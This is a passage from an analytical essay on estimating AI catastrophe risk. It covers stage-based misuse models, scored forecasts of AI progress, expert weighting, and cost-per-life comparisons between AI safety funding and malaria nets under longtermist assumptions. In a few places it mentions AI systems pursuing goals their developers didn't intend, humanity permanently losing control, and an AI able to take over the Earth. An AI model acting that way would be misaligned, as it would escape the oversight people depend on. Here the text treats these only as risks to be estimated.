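Since 2025 several teams have applied step-by-step models to smaller dangers, for which at least some of the inputs can come from records or tests. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Murray and colleagues (2025) that multiplies how often attackers try, how likely they are to complete every stage, and how much harm they do if they succeed. The modellers take a baseline from historical data, then ask experts how much an AI system with a given test score would raise each number.

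Suppose 100 groups each attempt ten cyberattacks a year. Each attack has five stages, each with a 60% chance of success, and a completed attack costs its victim $1 million. About 78 attacks succeed, causing $78 million in damage. If AI raises the chance of success at each stage to 70%, about 168 attacks succeed and the damage more than doubles. The model also shows which stage holds attackers back the most, and therefore where a defence would do the most good.

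To model cybercrime, Barrett and colleagues took their stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and used scores on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked both human experts and language models playing experts to estimate each input. Modellers who follow the framework fit a curve to the answers and draw from it thousands of times, which gives a range of yearly damage instead of a single figure. The teams hope that simulated experts will make it practical to estimate many more inputs. But a panel of language models can look more certain than it should, for the reason Kauk gave about language models' answers on extinction.

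These questions are much easier to test than Carlsmith's. A researcher can recruit people to attempt one stage of an attack with and without AI and count the successes, but nobody can run such a trial for the permanent loss of human control. The answers are less useful to the economist, though, because the models mostly estimate damage from deliberate misuse, and a figure in dollars per year is little help in estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe.

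Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found most of the basic problems unsolved, even for these smaller questions. Test scores show that an ability exists, but not how often people will use it or with what effect. Incident records seldom show whether AI played a part, and damage estimates vary so much between sources that it is hard to check a model against the past. Experts asked to fill these gaps struggle to give informed answers without such data. The baseline is also disappearing, because once most attackers use AI, nobody will be able to observe how they would have done without it.

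Researchers haven't agreed on how to connect the steps either. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified, according to the workshop paper. Five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45. If a skilled group is more likely to succeed at every stage, treating the stages as independent makes the estimated danger too low, as in the example of hard and easy control.

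A Bayesian network, a diagram of which events affect which others, can represent these links, and Jackson has proposed one with other colleagues. But an event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, can require 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them by judgement. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers who adapt to new defences, or governments that respond to a first disaster in time to prevent a second.

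## How past forecasts of AI turned out

A forecaster who can't give good reasons for a probability might still deserve trust if her earlier forecasts came true. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept this argument for forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores, but reject it for forecasts of extinction. Enough AI forecasts have now reached their target dates to examine both parts of this view.

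### The 2022 tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had known answers. They covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. AI did better than most participants had expected on three tests, which covered mathematics problems (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and questions about long texts (QuALITY). It also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that participants had given to these outcomes:

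| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The same advances in language models probably led to all four outcomes. If so, the outcomes are closer to a single piece of evidence, which favours the experts by about 2.5 to 1. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts' product would be about 65 times the superforecasters'.

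In climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Perhaps AI experts understood their subject better, or perhaps experts generally expect too much of their own technology and AI happened to be the field that moved fast. Four related outcomes aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

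Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

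The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change will score well on such questions, but it would also give extinction a probability of zero every year until it happened. The result gives the economist a reason to base short-range AI forecasts on measured trends, but it doesn't help her forecast an event that has no trend.

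### Whether accurate forecasters see more or less danger

The institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on these questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. The economist therefore can't use accuracy on these questions to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction and the experts' 3%.

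Forecasting skill may still be related to judgment about long-term risk, because a score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck, which makes real correlations look weaker. If the correlation between lasting skill and low estimates of risk were 0.3, and luck accounted for two thirds of the variation in scores, we would expect to observe a correlation of about 0.17. With 100 forecasters, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.2 in either direction, so researchers could easily miss the real one.

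The questions also did little to distinguish between the opposing views. People who were very worried about AI in 2100 mostly didn't make extreme forecasts about the next few years, so an uneventful few years wouldn't be evidence for or against their view. Even a strong correlation would help only if skill at three-year forecasts carries over to forecasts about the end of the century, which nobody has shown.

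The AI results weaken one of the superforecasters' arguments, that AI had disappointed people before, but have no bearing on the main one, that killing everyone would be hard. So the results should change the economist's estimate of when AI will arrive more than her probability of catastrophe given arrival.

On a question that resolves in 2030, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one, because both groups thought a no very likely.

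### Milestones from the surveys of researchers

AI Impacts also surveys experts on when AI will manage narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, pointed out that respondents expected AI to manage many of these tasks within a decade, so the results would eventually show which experts were reliable.

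Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, checked which milestones AI had reached by January 2022. The 2016 forecasts implied about four, and AI had reached two, a difference chance could explain. But both came earlier than respondents had expected. AI beat top poker players in 2019, about two years before the date by which respondents had thought this 50% likely. It beat the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020, more than 13 years before their 50% date. Researchers who answered a new survey about six months before the Atari result was published still put the 50% date at 2024.

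Levermore (2023) graded 32 tasks from the same survey in February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. He estimated that the experts had expected AI to manage about nine by then, and judged that it had managed ten. AI had progressed faster than expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics. The experts' Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, was 0.21. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Levermore also found that the experts would have done worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times sooner or later.

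He calls this a fairly good job, but giving every task the same 31% chance, the share AI managed, would also have scored 0.21. The experts were about right on how many tasks AI would manage, but their score is little evidence that they knew which ones. Nobody could have known the 31% in advance, though, and Levermore thinks his habit of rounding forecasts down made their score somewhat worse.

Grading the forecasts involves judgement. Zhang and colleagues counted the Atari milestone as reached, but Levermore, a year later, did not. The survey had asked when it would be feasible for a leading laboratory to achieve a task within a year, and outsiders often can't tell whether it is.

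Researchers seem to have underestimated AI progress in mathematics in particular. In 2016, the typical survey respondent thought AI was 35 years from winning the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. Less than two years later, AI reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Competition problems are easier than research, but the result makes it look doubtful that the novel will come first.

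These gradings are weak evidence of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between when respondents expected it and when they expected the milestones. If people who agree about milestones such as poker and novels can still disagree by decades about high-level machine intelligence, scoring their milestone forecasts won't show whose longer-range forecast to trust.

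### Enthusiasts' forecasts for 2025

People who expect very fast progress have made forecasts that are easier to score. At around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results:

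| Quantity | Forecast | Result | Forecasters were |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
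| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | Too fast |

They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it, so even a group this excited about AI could underestimate how fast it would advance.

The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The survey gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the error. A forecaster who started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only $19.2 billion, while revenue grew nearly fivefold.

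Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. A good explanation, from Epoch AI, is that people with long timelines may expect the same AI test scores as everyone else but doubt that the tests measure what matters, which a year of scores can't settle.

### How AI 2027 compares with events

The scenario *AI 2027* made numerical predictions for 2025. Its authors graded them in early 2026 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which measures how much of the predicted progress took place. For example, the scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion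 in October instead of in June as predicted.

The authors estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. They averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. However, they were assessing their own predictions, and they acknowledge that some of them described things that were already true.

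Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Events should turn out slower than a good median forecast about half the time, so slower progress than in the scenario doesn't by itself discredit the forecasters.

The grade was also a poor guide to what came next. AI Futures Project used the 65% figure, and allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, to calculate that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By November it thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. It had also graded AI's speed-up of software research as behind pace. The scenario's figure for that speed-up was 1.9 by the end of 2026, and the team's estimate in November was 1.7. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing,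 a prediction that looked too fast in early 2026 was nearly right by the end of the year.

Other forecasts of fast progress have mixed records or can soon be checked. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), one person's grading, rates three of its main predictions as on track, one as wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to judge. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply a definition precise enough to test, and put the chance of this at about 6%.

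### Whether anyone can detect inflated small probabilities

All these forecasts concern fairly likely events or measurable quantities. Extinction estimates may be much lower, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell from a track record whether someone habitually overstates small risks. They imagine two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always states the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. They ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score.

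Their answer is about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster more the less probability she gave to what happened, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that such overstatement is "simply empirically undetectable".

But in their example the two people forecast different events, so one may get easier questions by luck, and that luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill. Tournament organisers usually give everyone the same questions. The two forecasters would then score the same on every event with a probability above 1% and differ only on rarer ones.

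A rough calculation, made for this comparison and not taken from any published source, shows how much difference this makes. For an event with true probability p below 1%, the better forecaster's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is

p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99)

Averaged over all values of p from 0% to 1%, the advantage is about 0.00252 per event, with a standard deviation of about 0.0503. To be 95% sure that she comes out ahead, the number of events has to be about

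(1.645 × 0.0503 / 0.00252)² ≈ 1,080

If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, only one event in a hundred is this rare, so the total rises to about 108,000. These figures use a normal approximation. The better forecaster can fall behind if a few rare events happen, and allowing for that raises the figures to about 1,400 and 140,000. The total is still roughly a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's.

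Larger overstatements are easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If the 1% forecasts were right, the chance of seeing no events would be only about 5%, so the record would be strong evidence against them. "Undetectable" is therefore too strong a word, though 300 suitable questions is far more than the 38 from the tournament.

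Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Their footnote weakens this point. A forecaster who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 0.5%. That is about 50 times the lower figure, but it is also the probability she should use in an expected-value calculation.

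Forecasts of human extinction still cannot be scored. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to record it. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only about 1.03. There is also only one humanity, so forecasts cannot be checked against many independent cases.

Researchers could instead score forecasts of other rare events, such as plane crashes or coups in stable countries. This would identify forecasters who can't distinguish a 1% chance from one in a million. But success with events whose frequency is known is weak evidence of skill with one that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that if an accurate election forecaster announced that aliens would land within a year, her record on elections would be no reason to believe her.

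### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

If some experts forecast better than others, an analyst can give the better forecasters more weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for this. Experts answer perhaps ten test questions about quantities they don't know but the analyst does, or soon will. For each quantity, they give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

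If an expert is well calibrated, about 90% of the true values should lie between her low and high values, with half of those on each side of her middle value. The analyst scores each expert's calibration by calculating how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to do as badly as she did. If six of the ten true values lie outside her ranges, the probability is about 1 in 7,000, and she gets almost no weight. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the truth with wide enough ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration get none.

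Analysts have used the method to study nuclear accidents, volcanoes and food-borne disease. To check it, researchers calculate the weights from some of the test questions and score the weighted answers on the rest. The weighted answers usually beat a simple average, though some researchers have found only a small advantage. These checks show that skill carries over between similar questions, but it may not carry over when the real question is very different.

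Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, tried a much simpler version. They asked 157 AI experts test questions, but because not all of the answers were known yet, they only separated out the 41 experts who had claimed absolute certainty on at least one. Most of the forecasts did not differ clearly between this group and the other experts.

Timeline forecasts can now be tested on better questions, including next year's test scores and company revenues. Experts also disagree enough on some questions for the answers to be informative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at about 81%, while another quarter put it at only 30%. These problems are a set of famous problems in mathematics.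 A confirmed solution by then would favour the first group's forecast over the second's by nearly three to one.

The analyst still has to choose the questions, and in the tournament that choice would have decided which group got more weight. The experts did better on the four AI outcomes, the superforecasters did better on the climate questions, and neither group did better across all 38. For the probability of AI extinction, weighting the two groups' medians equally gives about 1.7%. Weighting the experts 2.5 to 1 gives about 2.3%, and 65 to 1 gives almost 3%. So even the reading of the record most favourable to the experts less than doubles the economist's estimate, and it assumes that people who predict test scores well also judge extinction risk well.

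Test questions about catastrophe would have to cover the points forecasters disagree on, such as how often AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend, or how quickly governments act after a serious incident. Some of these questions could resolve within a year or two. But nobody has shown that people who answer them well are also better at judging whether humanity would permanently lose control, so performance weights are much easier to justify for the economist's arrival date than for her probability of catastrophe.

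## How the estimates change which cause comes out ahead

Suppose the economist has $1 billion to give away and believes that, spent on AI safety, it would remove 1% of the risk that AI causes human extinction. Suppose also that she counts only the 8 billion people now alive. Each life she expects to save then costs

$1 billion ÷ (risk of extinction × share of the risk removed × 8 billion)

At a risk of 10%, the money lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. That is worth 8 million lives, at $125 each. Other estimates from the surveys and tournaments give very different answers:

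| Risk of extinction from AI | Who gave it | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | AI researchers, latest AI Impacts round | 8 million | $125 |
| 3% | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 2.4 million | $417 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters in the tournament | 304,000 | $3,300 |
| 0.088% | Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 70,000 | $14,200 |
| 1 in 30 million | The public, answering in odds | 2.7 | $375 million |

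(The researchers' 10% includes permanent disempowerment, so it is too high for extinction alone. The last row assumes that AI accounts for half of the 1 in 15 million that the public gave for extinction from any cause.)

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021), in figures updated in November 2025, puts the average cost of saving a life at $5,500 with malaria nets and $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, the lowest cost among its four top charities. On these assumptions, AI work is more cost-effective than nets if the risk is above about 0.23%, and more cost-effective than vitamin A if the risk is above about 0.36%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is just high enough to put AI work first, but the 0.088% estimate puts it last.

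When the two causes are this close, details the formula leaves out can change which one comes out ahead. Malaria mostly kills children under 5, who have more years ahead of them than the average person alive today. And if extinction came in 2070, perhaps half of today's 8 billion people would already have died of other causes, so the $3,300 would become $6,600. GiveWell's figures also vary, though much less. Two grants it made for malaria medicine in March 2024 cost about $3,500 per life in one Nigerian state and $6,500 in Togo.

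The lives saved by GiveWell's top charities are also more certain than those saved by AI work. GiveWell estimates that the $1.45 billion it directed to its current top charities from 2009 to 2024 will save about 340,000 people, and its *Our Top Charities* rates the evidence for nets as "exceptionally strong". At a risk of 0.38%, $1 billion of AI work saves a similar number on average, but it has a 1 in 26,000 chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody.

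Somebody who accepts a risk near 10% can put AI first without counting future people. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism, and that democratic governments can't use the longtermist argument because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive. A government can also justify funding AI work at a lower risk than a donor can. Under the formula, a government that would pay $2 million to save a life should fund the work at any risk above 1 in 160,000. The economist needs a risk more than 300 times higher, because she would fund the work only if it saved lives more cheaply than nets do.

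### The other guess

The result of this calculation depends as much on the 1% as on the risk of catastrophe. The 1% is a guess from *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021). They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise happen, and they admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide such figures.

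| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Cost per life at 10% risk | Cost per life at 0.38% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $330 |
| 1% | $125 | $3,300 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $33,000 |
| 0.01% | $12,500 | $330,000 |

A person who thinks AI is more dangerous may still have less reason to fund AI work, because the choice also depends on how much of the risk the money would remove. An alarmed researcher who puts the risk at 10% should still prefer bed nets if she thinks $1 billion would remove less than about 0.02% of that risk. A superforecaster who puts it at 0.38% should prefer AI work if he thinks the same money would remove 10% of it.

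It is hard to say which row is right. Experts in the 2025 Delphi study thought a worldwide effort might remove nearly half of some AI risks. Nobody gave a cost for such an effort, but if it were $50 billion, the effort would remove about 1% of those risks per $1 billion on average. Greaves and MacAskill's 1% described a small field, in which the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus spent under $30 million a year. They expect returns to diminish as funding grows, so the same sum should remove less risk in a field that already has more money.

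Safety work could also backfire, for instance by making dangerous systems easier to sell. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to say that harm is at least as likely as success. That seems right, but success may be only slightly more likely. If the money has a 60% chance of removing 1% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 1%, the expected reduction is only 0.2%, and each life saved costs five times as much as it would if the 1% reduction were certain.

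### Adding future generations

Greaves and MacAskill define strong longtermism as the view that the effects of our actions on the far future, roughly everything more than a century away, matter most. To estimate how many lives are at stake, they use scenarios by the researcher Toby Newberry, who multiplied the number of centuries civilisation might last by the number of lives each century could hold. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years, as a typical mammal species does, with 10 billion lives a century, the total is 10^14 lives. Settling the solar system gives 10^27, settling the Milky Way gives 10^36, and filling the Milky Way with conscious digital minds gives 10^45.

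The scenarios with the most future lives dominate any average. A 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives, however one divides the remaining 99.99% among other scenarios. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. They also try two lower figures, for readers who don't want the argument to depend on tiny chances of space settlement. The table shows the AI risk at which the economist's $1 billion would do as much good as nets, assuming the money still removes 1% of the risk.

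| Lives at stake | What the number assumes | AI risk at which AI work equals nets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Only people now alive count | 1 in 440 |
| 10^14 | A million years on Earth and no space settlement | 1 in 5.5 million |
| 10^18 | For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system | 1 in 55 billion |
| 10^24 | Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 1 in 55 quadrillion |

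The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches 10^14 by another route, a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years. Under that estimate, a risk of one in 30 million still leaves AI behind nets, at $30,000 per life. Under the estimate in the next row, the same risk gives $3 per life. Under the one in the last row, every nonzero answer that any survey has produced would put AI first. An online essay, *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, goes further and argues that even one chance in 10^16 of a future with 10^56 people gives 10^40 expected lives, so disputing the size of the future won't defeat the argument.

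The arithmetic is sound, but it makes surveys of AI risk almost irrelevant to the comparison with nets. It also makes the comparison unfair if only one side gets credit for long-run effects, and Greaves and MacAskill deliberately leave out those of nets. If 10^24 lives are at stake, $5,500 worth of nets that lowered the chance of extinction by one part in 10^20, perhaps by making a country slightly more stable, would be worth 10,000 lives from that effect alone. Nobody could measure such an effect or rule it out. Greaves and MacAskill can reply that work aimed at a risk should affect it more than work aimed at something else. That is plausible, but it is again a claim about the share of risk removed.

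Their own results for three dangers show where AI's lead comes from:

| Lives saved per $100 | If 10^24 are at stake | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The AI estimate assumes only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century, which is meant to be very cautious because expert estimates tend to fall between 1% and 10%. At the assumed cost of $4,000 per life, bed nets save 0.025 lives per $100, however large the future is assumed to be. On the smallest estimate of the future's size, asteroid work falls far short of nets and pandemic work falls slightly short. Only AI work, which has the weakest evidence, still comes out ahead of nets.

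AI comes out ahead of pandemics by a factor of about 5,000. The assumed risk of catastrophe is 22 times higher for AI, which explains only a small part of the gap. The rest comes from the assumption that removing 1% of the risk costs $1 billion for AI and $250 billion for pandemics. The $250 billion would pay for stronger health systems around the world, and Greaves and MacAskill say this figure is at the extreme upper end of the likely cost. A donor who funded narrower work on engineered diseases might do far better, so the table is weak evidence for funding work on AI over work on pandemics.

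Greaves and MacAskill also describe a case in which nets would win. If 10^14 lives are at stake, the AI risk is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk, saving a life costs $100,000. They call this combination unreasonable, though they admit the point is contentious. But the two percentages affect the cost only through their product. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and thinks $1 billion would remove one part in 100 million of it also gets $100,000 per life, without holding an unusual view about AI.

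### Why a higher risk may not make the work more valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this kind of calculation assumes humanity will have a long future once it survives the present danger. If each later century is just as dangerous, humanity will probably lose that future soon anyway.

He starts with a model by Toby Ord in which every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

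v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival secures the value of this century, v, and the value of the future after it, v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The work is therefore worth

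fr × v/r = fv

If the work removes a fixed fraction of the risk, its value doesn't depend on r, because a higher r means more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the work instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is high. Cutting the risk by one point is worth 0.05v if it starts at 20%, but 0.5v if it starts at 2%.

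When AI is one danger among several, removing a fraction f of the AI risk is worth fv times AI's share of the total risk. We can apply this to three of the estimates the economist started with, treating forecasts for 2100 as risks per century and assuming 10 billion lives per century.

| Risk from AI | Total risk | AI's share of the total | Cost per life if $1 billion removes 1% of the AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
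| 10% | 1 in 6 (Ord's estimate) | 60% | $17 |
| 0.38% | 1% (superforecasters) | 38% | $26 |
| 1 in 30 million | 1 in 15 million (the public) | 50% | $20 |

The cost per life differed by a factor of 3 million when she counted only the living. Here it differs by less than two, because people who think that extinction is very unlikely should also expect a very long future. (The last row needs the Earth to stay habitable for longer than it probably will, which would roughly double the cost.)

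AI work still looks far better than nets in all three rows. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has *astronomical* value, and the model does raise the cost per life from about a ten-billionth of a dollar, on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, to about $20. Whether nets come out ahead depends on the share of risk removed. In the first row, they do if $1 billion removes less than about 0.003% of the AI risk.

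Thorstad then looks for changes to the model that would restore the astronomical value of reducing risk. If each century is worth more than the last, because there are more people or they live better, risk reduction is worth more, but its value also falls more steeply as risk rises. It is worth fv/r if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, and fv(2 − r)/r² if value grows as the square of that number. Under the squared growth, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5v at a 20% risk and about 50,000v at a 0.2% risk. Without growth, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five ninths of v if the risk starts at 20%.

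### The time of perils

One change does work. Suppose that the danger is high for a few centuries and then falls to a very low level for good. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. If the peril lasts N centuries and the yearly danger afterwards is small enough to make the safe future worth S, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

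fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × S

The first part can never exceed v. The second can be enormous, provided that the peril is short and the later risk very low. With a 20% risk per century during the peril, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth:

| Risk per century after the peril | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
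| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

A later risk of 0.01% per century makes the safe future worth about 10,000 centuries, or 10^14 lives. So even the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates relies on values close to those in the bottom row. Under this hypothesis, a higher risk today can make the work more valuable again, but only up to a point, because the second part of the formula is largest when r equals 1/N. If the peril lasts ten centuries, raising the risk from 10% to 20% lowers the value of the work, because humanity becomes much less likely to survive the other nine.

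Sagan and Ord expect the danger to fall because humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds that their accounts give little detail, and tests one part of them. If every nation cared about all of humanity instead of only its own citizens, a country with 5% of the world's people would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as it has now. That increase is large, but much smaller than the fall in risk the hypothesis requires.

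Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in a 2020 paper that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should move workers and research into safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments, but objects that in the model the danger comes from consumption, while people who fear AI or engineered diseases blame new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a technique for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could send one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others. A commenter on an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, suspected that the model's result depends mainly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk quickly, but had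 not checked.

Others hope to protect humanity by settling space. That would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 per century. As Thorstad points out, a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop an AI system able to take over the Earth.

The argument most relevant to the economist is that a well-controlled superintelligent AI might end the time of perils by managing every other danger. Thorstad leaves this argument unanswered because of its length and difficulty. Greaves and MacAskill give a related reason to expect AI to settle things permanently. A system in charge of civilisation could copy itself indefinitely and would not age, so its goals might last as long as civilisation does. If so, the period around its arrival could matter far more than an ordinary dangerous century. Nobody has seen such a system, and people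 might never build one or trust it with that much power.

Even an unlikely hypothesis can greatly raise the expected value, though. If the economist gives only a 10% chance to the version in which the peril lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth at least 16v, compared with 0.1v if the danger never falls. To dismiss the hypothesis, she would have to give it a probability well below one in a thousand. Thorstad's objections are good reasons for doubt, but they don't obviously justify a probability that low.

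### Background risk and falling birth rates

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies the same reasoning to published estimates. Nick Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, because 10^16 more people could live on Earth. But those people will exist only if humanity survives for ten million centuries. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires a risk below about two in a million in every century. If today's risk is anywhere near 20%, reaching that level would take a far larger reduction than a millionth of a percentage point.

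He also reworks a model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the source of the $250 billion for pandemics. They had multiplied the risk of a biological catastrophe by all the years of life in a million-year future, ignoring other dangers. One of their three ways of estimating the biological risk gives a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending also lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best health charities is about $100, so the first correction alone reverses the ranking. At a total risk of 1%, health charities come out ahead only after the second correction.

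In Greaves and MacAskill's scenario of a million years on Earth, a 20% risk per century cuts the expected number of future lives from 10^14 to 4 × 10^10, and a 1% risk cuts it to 10^12. The expected number stays larger in scenarios with space settlement, but only because Thorstad generously assumes that the settlers are there from the start. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and about a one-in-five-billion chance of lasting a hundred.

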